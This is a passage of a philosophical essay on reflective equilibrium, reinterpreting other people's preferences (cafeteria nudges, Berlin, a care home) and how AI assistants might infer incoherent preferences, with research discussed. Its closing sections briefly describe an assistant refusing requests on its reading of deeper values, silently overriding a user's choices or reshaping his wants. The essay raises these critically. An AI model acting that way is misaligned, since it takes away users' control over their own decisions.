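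In each case, part of the point of the rules is that people can use them. Physicists have no such reason to make their theories agree with anyone's intuitions, and Millgram says that metaphysicians who look for the basic constituents of the universe by matching theories to intuitions are only pretending.

By this standard, the method seems reasonable for someone deciding how to live. Ruth has to act on her principles, probably for years, and she is unlikely to keep to ones that make no sense to her. But Millgram's justification doesn't extend to finding out what she meant when she first said that Clare should be free, because an interpretation that is easy for her to live with can still be false.

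Millgram also denies that equilibrium guarantees coherence. He compares it to the platform of a political party that changes one part to keep one faction from leaving and another part to keep a second faction. The platform may be stable, but nobody should expect it to be coherent. Ruth's definition is somewhat similar. It lets Ruth choose Clare's career, which satisfies her wish for control, and still call Clare "free", which satisfies her wish for Clare to be free.

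Some defenders reply to objections like Millgram's that philosophers have no alternative to reflective equilibrium, because any other method would also have to start from something they already believe. Critics answer that a method broad enough to include every argument is nearly empty. Scanlon largely agrees, but he points out that the method still forbids people to declare in advance that some class of judgements is justified, or to leave a class out. So Ruth may bring in her new definition, but she also has to consider Clare's judgement that she isn't free.

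### More than one equilibrium

Rawls accepted that even one person might be able to reach several equilibria. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with five initial commitments and two possible principles. Each principle implies three of the commitments, contradicts one and has no implication for the fifth. The two resulting positions have the same total score, so the model picks between them at random. Two people could therefore start with the same five commitments and end up with opposite views on two of them.

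Brun describes three ways in which this can happen outside the model:

- People may deal with the conflicts in a different order.
- They may give different weights to simplicity, scope and their initial commitments.
- They may face several equally good adjustments and simply have to pick one.

Order can also affect the judgements themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study in which professional philosophers' judgements about moral cases varied with the order and wording of the questions, even among experts on the topic.

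If people may also choose what their words mean, they can reach many more equilibria. Ruth could keep the ordinary sense of "free" and redefine her own role instead. "I should see to it that Clare does what is good for her" might mean that Ruth should advise her well and then let her decide, and "I should choose Clare's career" might mean that Ruth should recommend one. All three sentences then fit together, and the position again scores 1. But Clare can now become a chef, whereas she has to study pharmacy if Ruth redefines "free". Ruth's three sentences and the scoring method are the same in both cases, so her choice of meanings decides the result.

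Defenders of reflective equilibrium accept that there can be several equilibria. Scanlon holds that two conflicting views may be equally justified, which he regards as pluralism rather than relativism. Brun adds that some disagreements are harmless because the theories serve different purposes or rest on different background assumptions. These replies are plausible for two philosophers writing separate books about democracy, but they help Ruth less, because she can't both overrule Clare and let her decide.

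Scanlon's other suggestion is more useful to Ruth. When two people reach different equilibria, he would retrace their steps to ask where they diverged and who had the better reason at that point. Ruth can do this with her two sets of meanings if she writes the old and new senses as separate sentences. She would find that she gave up Clare's right to decide in one case and her own wish to decide for Clare in the other. Neither position is perfectly faithful, and Ruth can ask which loss she has better reason to accept.

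## Who may reinterpret another person's preferences?

If Ruth misunderstands what she wants for Clare, Clare ends up studying pharmacy. The danger is greater when people reinterpret the preferences of those they have power over. A doctor may have to decide what an unconscious patient would want, and a ruler may claim to know what the people really want. Economists have developed some of the most explicit methods for making such claims, and their standard example is a cafeteria.

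### What do diners really want?

Diners tend to take the food at the front of a cafeteria counter. Something has to be at the front, so the cafeteria's director influences what people eat whether she means to or not. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the example famous in *Nudge* (2008), argue that she cannot give diners what they would choose on their own, because there is no such thing if their choices depend on the display. They advise her to pick the arrangement that makes diners better off "as judged by themselves".

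A cafeteria director can't tell what diners judge best for themselves just from what they buy. Thaler and Sunstein think people often make decisions they wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The director therefore has to work out what each diner would choose under those conditions, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Under this approach, a diner who buys cake can be interpreted as preferring fruit but failing to act on that preference.

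Purification is most convincing when there is an independent way to recognise a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the method but accept it for households that overpay for identical energy because the tariffs are complicated. The mistake is recognisable in this case because nearly everyone prefers a lower price for the same thing.

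Other inconsistencies give the director less evidence of what people prefer. In a 1990 experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, but students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In a 1998 experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of day affected their choices, but we don't know which snack they really preferred.

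### A diner with no weaknesses

Infante and colleagues imagine a diner called Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner should choose the same dessert however the two are displayed.

They see no reason why he should. He could say that "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" are different options, just as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying at home. Hausman would reject this redescription because a cake's position doesn't affect its value. But even if SuperReasoner agrees, he may find that nothing he knows settles whether the pleasure of cake outweighs the benefits of fruit. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If rationality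 required him to have a ranking, he could make one up, but the director would learn nothing about Joe from it.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification models each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent. The distinction some psychologists draw between fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking doesn't show that slow thinking could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself. Slow thinking may have evolved to help fast thinking with difficult problems.

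Joe may have a hidden preference for fruit, but their argument shows that the director can't assume this just because Joe's choices are inconsistent.

A later defence of purification, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to do without the inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. This avoids a doubtful claim about psychology. But many consistent rankings could replace Joe's inconsistent choices, so the director would still need a reason to pick the one with fruit at the top.

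### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify what Joe prefers without imagining a perfect reasoner inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. This is a claim about an ordinary person, and Joe can confirm or dispute it.

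In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond by adding detail to Joe's story. Joe values his health and appearance, but also small pleasures. He thinks people should usually keep their resolutions, but not rigidly. He regrets the cake when he is looking in the mirror and isn't hungry. In the cafeteria he thinks the cake is worth it, and he would have regretted having to eat fruit if he had been unable to afford the cake. If we asked Joe which of these moods reflects his true self, his answer might depend on where we asked him.

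Hausman's reply is strongest when Joe's opinion stays the same. If he says at the counter, at the mirror and on holiday that he would rather not eat cake, we don't need a theory of inner agents to believe him. But if his opinion changes with his surroundings, a director who goes by what he says at the mirror is using her own judgement about which opinion to believe.

Someone who correctly interprets another person's preferences isn't automatically entitled to act on that interpretation. Hausman endorses purifying preferences to measure welfare, but he and Brynn Welch have reservations about nudges that exploit flaws in people's decision-making. They think such nudges, unlike rational persuasion, reduce people's control over their own choices.

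### The doctor's corrections

In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a mathematical form of purification for cases such as an unconscious patient. Suppose the patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, and the answers violate independence in the same way as the common choices between Allais's gambles. The doctor could apply their method like this:

1. She uses the answers to estimate how much weight the patient gives to each probability. For example, a drop from 100 to 99 per cent may matter more to the patient than a drop from 11 to 10 per cent.
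2. She treats the unequal weights as a bias and replaces them with the actual probabilities.
3. She chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility according to the corrected model.

Infante and colleagues object to the second step. The survey told the patient the probabilities, and someone who has just read "1 per cent" is unlikely to think it means something else. The patient's answers appear to come from false beliefs about probability only if we assume that the patient was trying to maximise expected utility.

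Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are controversial and defend the method partly as the best available when a doctor has to decide with imperfect data. Infante and colleagues accept this more modest defence. They compare the doctor to an economist whose model allows each worker only one home, and who has to pick one address for a worker with two. They call this "regularisation". A doctor who regularises the patient's answers can make the same decision as one who purifies them, but she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

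### Keep the choices, discard the suspect ones

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences altogether. Roughly, they rank one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes chooses each over the other, they leave the two unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel allow a policymaker to discard choices that people made while mistaken about their options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a car coming from the right. We shouldn't infer that he wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel want the policymaker to have evidence that the person failed to take in or process information, such as a test of what the person knew, and not just an expert's dislike of the choice.

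To compare the approaches, suppose the cafeteria sells cake, fruit and rice pudding. When cake and fruit are both there, Joe takes whichever is nearer the front. He takes the pudding only if the other two have run out. The director might reach any of these conclusions:

| Approach | Ranking | What the director should do |
|---|---|---|
| Purification, if she thinks Joe buys cake from lack of self-control | Fruit, then cake, then pudding | Put the fruit at the front |
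| Purification, if she thinks Joe takes fruit only because he overlooks the cake | Cake, then fruit, then pudding | Put the cake at the front |
| Hausman, if Joe consistently says that health matters more to him than sweets | Fruit above cake | Count fruit as better for Joe, but be wary of steering him |
| Bernheim and Rangel, using every choice | Cake and fruit above pudding, but neither above the other | Keep cake or fruit in stock, and put either at the front |
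| Bernheim and Rangel, if a pillar hid the fruit whenever cake was at the front | Fruit, then cake, then pudding | Put the fruit at the front |
| Infante and colleagues | No claim about a hidden ranking | If she needs a ranking, admit that she made it |

In the first two rows, the director draws opposite conclusions from the same purchases, because her theory of Joe's mistakes determines the result. In the fifth row she also relies on a claim about a mistake, but anyone can check whether there is a pillar. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, the key difference between such approaches is whether they infer people's preferences by assuming that these don't depend on context or by respecting the choices people make.

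Bernheim and Rangel prove that their strict ranking never runs in a circle, so long as we know what the person would choose from every possible menu. Maurice, whose choices between pairs of holidays do run in a circle, never chooses mountaineering when he could go to Rome, and never chooses home when he could go mountaineering. The method therefore ranks Rome above mountaineering and mountaineering above home. It leaves home and Rome unranked because he chooses home when those are the only two options, but Rome when he could have any of the three. If his employer is giving him one of the three holidays as a prize, the method recommends Rome.

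This may be bad advice. If his employer decides, Maurice refuses nothing and can't look like a coward, so he might enjoy a week at home most. Bernheim and Rangel recognize that redescribing options causes trouble when someone else takes over a decision. An employer can't give Maurice the option "home, after Maurice refused mountaineering". They suggest leaving such features out of the description, although they allow other analysts to draw the line elsewhere. The employer needs to know Maurice's reason as well as his choices.

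### Berlin and the "real" self

A cafeteria director who misreads Joe costs him a slice of cake, but governments can do much worse. Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, distinguished negative freedom, which is the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, which is being one's own master. He warned that rulers could turn the second idea into an excuse for oppression. The argument goes roughly like this:

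1. People are free when they govern themselves.
2. Someone ruled by passion or ignorance isn't governing themselves, so what counts is the will of their rational or "real" self.
3. Wiser people, or the state, know what that real self wants.
4. When they force someone to do it, they are therefore making that person free.

TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin’s Two Concepts of Liberty* quotes Berlin as saying that, on this view, those with the highest insight "may exercise compulsion to rationalise the irrational section of society". In a 1962 television interview, reproduced on the web page *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin said that people may stop caring how much anyone controls them if they think the control comes from themselves, or from a nation or church that represents them.

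Berlin thought that laws sometimes had to limit freedom for the sake of justice or security, and he accepted that coercing people might occasionally be good for them. But he objected to the claim that it isn't coercion because they secretly want it. As he put it, "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". Ruth makes the same mistake when she counts her choice of career as Clare's freedom.

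Purifying Joe's preferences doesn't entitle anyone to force him to eat fruit, and he can still choose the cake, so it would be unfair to treat Thaler and Sunstein as apologists for tyranny. But a director who purifies his preferences relies on something like the second and third steps of the argument, since she attributes a wish to a more rational Joe and claims to know what it is. Joe would have more reason to worry about how she knows this if she could also remove the cake.

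### Holding someone to a resolution

People sometimes act against their own aims, and others can sometimes see this more clearly than they can. A passer-by who pulls the American visitor out of the road is right about what the visitor wants, and the visitor will probably agree a few seconds later.

The best justification for refusing someone what they want now is that they asked for the refusal in advance. Suppose Joe asks the cashier on Monday not to sell him cake for the rest of the month. On Thursday he wants some, and she refuses. She is acting on what Joe said about this temptation rather than on her theory of what is good for him.

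Critics can reply that Monday's Joe has no more authority than Thursday's. Bernheim and Rangel discuss people who prefer one option in advance and another when the time comes. Some would say that only the earlier choice is free from temptation, and others that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. We could ask Joe which choice should count, but if we ask him on Monday, he is again answering at a distance from the cake. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that such choices between choices can't settle the matter unless we arbitrarily give them a higher status.

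On Monday Joe gave the cashier permission to refuse him cake, and this can justify her refusal even if he sincerely wants cake on Thursday. She doesn't need to know which Joe is the real one. She can truthfully say "You asked me not to", whereas "You don't really want it" may be false. Unless Joe agreed to be refused whatever he says later, he should be able to cancel the arrangement, perhaps with a day's notice so that a passing craving isn't enough.

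Joe's permission covers only what he agreed to. If the cashier also refuses him biscuits because she thinks his deeper aim is to be healthy, she is interpreting his preferences again and can no longer appeal to his request.

### Four ways to wrong Walter

An interpreter with power can do several kinds of harm, and they don't always occur together. Suppose Walter, who lives in a care home, tells the staff that he wants to walk in the garden alone and that he doesn't want to fall again. The manager locks the garden door and writes in Walter's care plan that he wants to feel secure.

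- She has silently overridden a preference. The wish to walk alone is missing from the plan, so a new nurse won't know that the locked door frustrates it. If the manager had written "Walter wants to go out alone, but I have decided against it", she would still have overridden him, but other people could have questioned her decision.
- She may have inserted her own values. Perhaps she fears falls more than Walter does, since she would have to explain one to his family. This could happen even if Walter had no firm view for her to override.
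- She may leave him no way to object. If Walter rattles the door and she takes this as a sign that he is anxious and needs more security, then nothing he does can count against her reading.
- She has hidden a real conflict. Walter can't have both complete safety and solitary walks, and he might have accepted some risk of falling, or used a walking frame, if someone had asked him. This harm can occur without any bad faith, and even if Walter is happy with what she wrote.

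### Which safeguards help?

Three obvious safeguards are to get Walter's informed endorsement of the new reading, to let him reject it, and to keep a record of what he originally said. Each of them works against some of these harms better than others:

| Harm | Informed endorsement | Chance to reject the reading | Record of the original words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference silently overridden | Helps if he learns what the reading leaves out | Helps only if he knows about the reading | Helps most, because others can see what is missing |
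| The interpreter's values inserted | Helps a little, but she may influence his answer | Helps if he can refuse without penalty | Helps others to compare her reading with his words |
| Every objection reinterpreted | Doesn't help if she treats a refusal as confusion | Helps most, if his "no" counts whatever she thinks caused it | Helps an outsider to notice the pattern |
| A real conflict hidden | May make it worse, because a tidy reading is pleasant to accept | Helps only if he notices the conflict | Helps most, if it keeps both statements |

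A person's endorsement of a reinterpretation is weaker evidence than it seems. People often accept and defend opinions they never expressed, so Walter might sincerely agree that he had meant security even if he had not. The manager can reduce this risk by asking an open question before she suggests an answer. She should also tell him what will follow from his answer, because he may answer "Do you want to feel secure?" differently from "Do you want us to lock the garden door?"

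Walter's chance to reject a reading of his preferences means little if the manager decides what counts as a rejection. Before she acts, she could write down what would show that she was wrong, such as Walter asking for the key on three different days. That would make it harder for her to explain his requests away. Even if he rejects the reading, the door might stay locked, because she may still have a duty to prevent a serious accident. But she would have to defend the lock as a restriction on Walter instead of presenting it as his wish.

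A record can't stop her from locking the door. It should keep Walter's words separate from her interpretation of them, and someone with some power over her, such as an inspector or his daughter, needs to read it. But a record is the only one of the three safeguards that still works when the person can't answer, as with the unconscious patient.

When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who can still decide for themselves. This is more disciplined than asking the manager what she would want, but someone has to decide who counts as similar. If Walter spent forty years as a mountain guide, the choices of typical men his age may not show how much risk he would accept for a walk in the garden.

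## How should an AI system read preferences that do not cohere?

Suppose Maurice asks an AI assistant to book his next holiday. The assistant can see from years of bookings that he chooses a week at home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over a week at home. Maurice has never noticed that these choices form a cycle.

To build AI systems that act as people wish, researchers often start by having the system infer preferences from behaviour. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the numerical values that best explain a person's choices. Since people make mistakes, it usually assumes they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

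This assumption works badly for Maurice. Suppose he has faced each pair of holidays equally often and always made the same choice from each. If home is worth 10 points, Rome 7 and mountaineering 4, the formula makes his first two choices likely, but makes it very unlikely that he would go mountaineering when he could stay at home. With β at 1, he would make all three choices together only about once in 450 tries. If the holidays were all worth the same, he would do so once in eight tries, and no other values make these choices more likely. The assistant would therefore conclude that Maurice doesn't mind where he goes, and might book whatever was cheapest.

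### Any goal fits any behaviour

The assistant could instead try to learn Maurice's mistakes along with his goals. But in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's errors. They assume the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer couldn't help.

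Any goal then fits the behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. All five of these explanations fit Maurice's choices:

| What Maurice wants | How he turns this into choices |
|---|---|
| Rest, interesting sights and a reputation for courage | Fairly sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Exhaustion, boredom and a reputation for cowardice | By pursuing the opposite of what he wants, with the same mistakes |
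| Nothing | By following a fixed list of choices |
| To make exactly the choices he makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the choices he makes | As badly as possible |

The fourth explanation gives a value of 1 to everything he chooses and 0 to everything he refuses. Tagging every option with its alternative produced the same scores, so this explanation has the same emptiness problem.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that this doesn't help:

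1. Any explanation that fits Maurice's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. The last three explanations in the table need only that program and a little extra code. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. The second explanation is the first one with two minus signs added, one to reverse the goal and one to reverse the planner. The two are about equally simple.
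4. The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the last three, because it has to include exactly how biased Maurice is in each situation.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the finding that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, affect how much people will pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the third step is troubling even without the fourth, because it means the assistant can't use simplicity to decide whether to book what Maurice wants or what he dreads.

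The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code. A specially designed language could express the sensible explanation in a single character, but its designer would already need to know which explanation was right.

They conclude that the system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People presumably share many of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

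*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests one possible assumption, that people make good use of their limited time and thinking power. This would count against the second explanation, because Maurice would be wasting his effort if he carefully worked out how to get what he wanted and then did the reverse. The assumption is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether his fear of looking like a coward is a goal or a mistake.

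### Keeping a value when its object turns out to be something else

A different kind of normative assumption concerns what should happen to people's values when they learn more about the world. The article *Rescuing the utility function* on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI alignment, proposes that if something we value turns out to be made of something else, we should by default value that other thing in the same way.

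The article's example is a species that values warmth for its own sake, and not just for how it feels. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members of the species despair, because a picture of tiny particles bumping into each other doesn't feel warm, and they conclude that heat never existed. Others reason that heat was always moving particles. They still have all the warmth they thought they had, and they still prefer a warm summer to a cold one.

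Arbital describes three agents who might result from this discovery:

- A confused agent still has feelings about warmth but doesn't know how they apply to particles. It wants to resolve the confusion.
- An indifferent agent has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back.
- A third agent feels about the motion of particles as people used to feel about warmth.

The indifferent agent and the one that values physical heat are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. Arbital admits that a desire for coherence therefore doesn't determine which of them the confused agent should become. It appeals instead to the confused agent's remaining intuitions, and suggests that it wouldn't be very sensible to end up valuing nothing. This argument wouldn't persuade someone who was already indifferent, but such a person has no confusion to resolve.

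When something people value turns out not to exist, they shouldn't always transfer the value to the nearest substitute. Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and came to value the fluid itself. On learning that it doesn't exist, they could look for the most similar thing, perhaps electricity. Or they could go back to their original feeling about warmth and start from there, which seems much more reasonable. The man who wanted burial because he expected the resurrection of the body could do the same.

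Arbital extends the idea to inconsistent preferences. Psychologists can show that people's preferences conflict, so strictly speaking nobody has a utility function, which would assign a consistent value to every outcome. Arbital argues that we should still recover some reasonably coherent preferences from the conflicting ones, because the alternative is to say that nobody wants anything.

Maurice's case is harder than the case of warmth. Learning what heat is made of doesn't change the order of summers and winters, but the assistant has to overrule one of Maurice's choices or split an option, and the default doesn't specify which.

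### What Maurice would want if he knew more

Arbital's preferred way of recovering coherent preferences is extrapolated volition, meaning what a person would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In the example from *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think your friend would want it if they knew what was in the fridge. The article also covers what people would want if they had more time to consider arguments, knew themselves better, and had more self-control.

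The article presents extrapolated volition as a way to rescue the word "right". Many people feel that rightness is a basic property of some actions, but it argues that no such property exists. People can still keep most of what they believed about rightness if the word refers to the answer their own way of thinking would reach under better conditions. They can still be wrong about what is right, just as they can miscount the apples on a table. Taking a pill that made murder seem right wouldn't make murder right, because "right" refers to what the person's way of thinking before the pill would lead to.

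The article names reflective equilibrium as one of the closest earlier ideas. Like reflective equilibrium, extrapolated volition has difficulties with multiple end points, and it has others of its own. If we imagine Maurice with more self-control, we have to decide which part of him should be in control. We also need to tell good arguments from ones that would merely change his mind. Arbital raises both problems without solving them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice.

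The lemonade is also an unusually safe example, because the friend can look at the glass and refuse it. Someone who relies on a long chain of imagined learning and reflection may not be able to check the result.

### Translating a goal into a new model

Arbital gives a principle for carrying values over but no procedure. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had already tried to supply one for simple artificial agents. Its example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can step left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places, so its goal was defined for a corridor that doesn't exist.

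The method matches the new places with the old ones like this:

1. For each new place, guess the probability that it corresponds to each old place. Make similar guesses in the other direction.
2. Translate a new place into the old model, use the old model to predict where a step would lead, and translate the answer back. Compare this with what the new model predicts.
3. Make the same comparison for what the agent would see, and then repeat both comparisons with the two models swapped.
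4. Adjust the guesses until the total mismatch is as small as possible.
5. Give each new place the average value of the old places that it corresponds to, weighted by probability.

In de Blanc's best result from ten runs, the ends matched the ends, and the new middle place was split almost evenly between the two old middle places. The last column below shows what would happen if the agent had instead valued the four old places at 0, 4, 6 and 10:

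| New place | Corresponding old place | Value if only the right end matters | Value in the second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 4 |
| Third | Second or third, about half each | 0 | 5 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 6 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 10 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computing power for large models. He mainly wanted to get other people working on the problem.

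The method also relies on the structure of the two models and ignores the reason for the goal. De Blanc mentions that one could just about defend standing one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected. This would be correct if the designer had wanted the agent to stand three steps from a door at the left end, and had said "the right end" only because they expected that to be the same place. The agent cannot tell from either model which the designer meant.

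The method also cannot resolve a conflict, because it needs a consistent set of values to translate. It could help the assistant if Maurice ranked his holidays consistently and then the map of Europe changed.

### Going west on a round world

The corridor agent started with a clear goal, but Armstrong (2020), in *Go west, young man!*, thinks that most human preferences are strong views about poorly defined concepts. People form these preferences in familiar surroundings, and the concepts stop applying clearly in new surroundings. He imagines a dying parent who gives their child an old map, a compass and the instruction to go west. Neither knows the world is round. The instruction is clear enough at first but becomes less clear towards the edge of the map.

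In the comments under *Go west, young man!*, one reader lists several things the parent might have meant:

- If the aim is to travel as far west as possible, the child should board a space station that orbits westward.
- If the aim is to reach the most westerly longitude, the child should find the line where mapmakers cut the globe and stand just to the east of it.
- If there is a pot of gold a few miles to the west, the child should stop there.

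The reader concludes that we need to know why the parent gave the instruction, since the words don't settle it. That helps when the parent had a definite reason. But another commenter replies that most moral preferences are just as unclear once their possible meanings conflict, so asking for the reason may not help.

Armstrong's main example is the principle that sick people deserve sympathy. The writer Scott Alexander recommends deciding whether it covers obesity by replacing the question of what counts as a disease with more specific ones, such as who deserves sympathy and whom doctors should treat. We might then ask whether shaming people makes them less likely to be obese. If it doesn't, shaming them is wrong, because it does harm for no benefit.

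Armstrong finds this convincing, but points out that it isn't the principle we started with. Many people learned as children to be kind to the sick, and never thought of this as a conclusion about the effects of shaming. He thinks that analysing the concept in this way generally discards some of our values, and that we should decide when that loss is worth accepting. A commenter disagrees, and thinks the analysis only breaks the values down into more basic parts.

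Either of them could be right about a particular person. Suppose scolding people with pneumonia made them recover faster. Someone who would then happily scold them had probably cared about the effects all along, so the analysis has discarded nothing, but if they still thought that a person with pneumonia deserved kindness, it has discarded part of what they valued. Armstrong similarly asks whether people who defend religious rituals for holding a community together would cheerfully give up the rituals if television or Facebook games held it together better.

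### Preferences as evidence of values

If preferences depend on reasons that are only partly visible, an AI system might do better to look for the reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values, such as honesty, health and beauty. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages:

1. **Evaluate:** the person judges the options separately by each value that seems relevant.
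2. **Commensurate:** they weigh these judgements against each other as far as they can, in a way that may depend on the context.
3. **Decide:** they act on the resulting ranking, which may leave some options uncompared.

This model can produce Maurice's circular preferences without any mistake on his part, because his reputation matters only when he might refuse to go mountaineering. His preferences are still incoherent, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this because they deny that rationality requires a complete and consistent ranking of everything.

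On this view, the preferences people express are information about what matters, and an AI system shouldn't aim simply to satisfy them. An assistant should instead meet the standards for a good assistant. It shouldn't be too sure it knows what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it should help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. This could justify refusing to help with something the person would plainly regret. It is also dangerous, because the manager who locked Walter's garden door could have said she was respecting his deeper values.

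### Asking the same question twice

Expressed preferences may be poor evidence if they change from one day to the next. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and their past violent crimes.

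Participants made 60 choices in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. To make the repeated pairs harder to recognise, Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and which patient was on the left. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. If someone departs from their usual answer one time in five, independently each time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 32 per cent of the time, so a system that asked only once could easily learn the wrong preference.

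Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models for different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. They then divided people by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median:

| | More stable models | Less stable models |
|---|---|---|
| More stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
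| Less stable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

AI models trained on an individual's choices made mistakes more often with people who were unstable in both ways. For one kind of model, the error rate for these people was 16 percentage points higher than for people who were stable in both.

The people with more stable answers tended to base their choices on fewer features as the study went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have been tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should probably follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but that choices alone don't show which it is. The participants were ordinary people making imaginary decisions, so doctors might well be more consistent. But the study is probably still evidence about unnoticed conflicts, because few participants can have realised that they were contradicting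 themselves.

### When asking changes the answer

An assistant that asks people about their preferences and chooses which options to show them can also change those preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably help to shape what people want, so researchers should set limits on this influence. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and abstract values. Their proposal is theoretical and includes no experiment.

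One of their five proposed limits is on conflict between the layers. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on measure how strongly the layers disagree at successive times, the system must keep the total below some tolerance:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ tolerance

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later conflicts count for less. Suppose γ is 1, the layers disagree by 0.5 each week and the tolerance is 3. The system would exceed that tolerance in the seventh week unless it reduced the conflict.

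An AI system might make someone's preferences cohere by helping them think, or by changing what they want. An assistant could show Maurice pictures of sunny summits until he longed to go mountaineering, and his wants would then agree with his wish to seem brave. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with what would have happened under some other policy. They also require that people would later endorse the outcome, that the system doesn't make them more mistaken about facts, and that it preserves their options when it is unsure what they want.

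These limits are sensible, but Kanwal and Tran leave open how to identify the layers, how to measure disagreement and how much of it to tolerate. Their measure of conflict could also miss Maurice's circle if all three preferences belonged to the same layer.

### A conflict Maurice hasn't noticed

None of these proposals was written with Maurice in mind, but each suggests something different for his assistant to do:

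| Source | What the assistant might do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Adopt an assumption about his goals or mistakes before drawing any conclusion | His choices can't show that the assumption is false |
| Arbital on rescuing values | Find a coherent ranking close to his present preferences | Three rankings are equally close, each reversing one preference |
| Arbital on extrapolated volition | Predict what he would want if he noticed the circle and thought about it | He may never learn that the assistant made this prediction |
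| de Blanc | Nothing, until his holidays have consistent values | Someone else may supply the values |
| Armstrong | Find out what "a week at home" means to him, and check what a finer description leaves out | He may never have meant anything definite |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Look for the values behind his choices, and let him decide if they don't settle the matter | It may infer the wrong values |
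| Kanwal and Tran | Keep his options open, perhaps with a refundable booking | It may change his preferences and count this as resolving the conflict |
| Keswani and colleagues | Show him the inconsistency if he seems to want to weigh each case carefully | He may change an answer just because someone questioned it |

The assistant could follow several of these suggestions without telling Maurice that his preferences form a circle. If it quietly decided that his trips to the mountains were mistakes and booked Rome, he might have a pleasant week and never find out that he could have objected. Telling him lets him object, but the assistant can't raise every inconsistency. It makes sense to start with the ones that affect what it is about to book.

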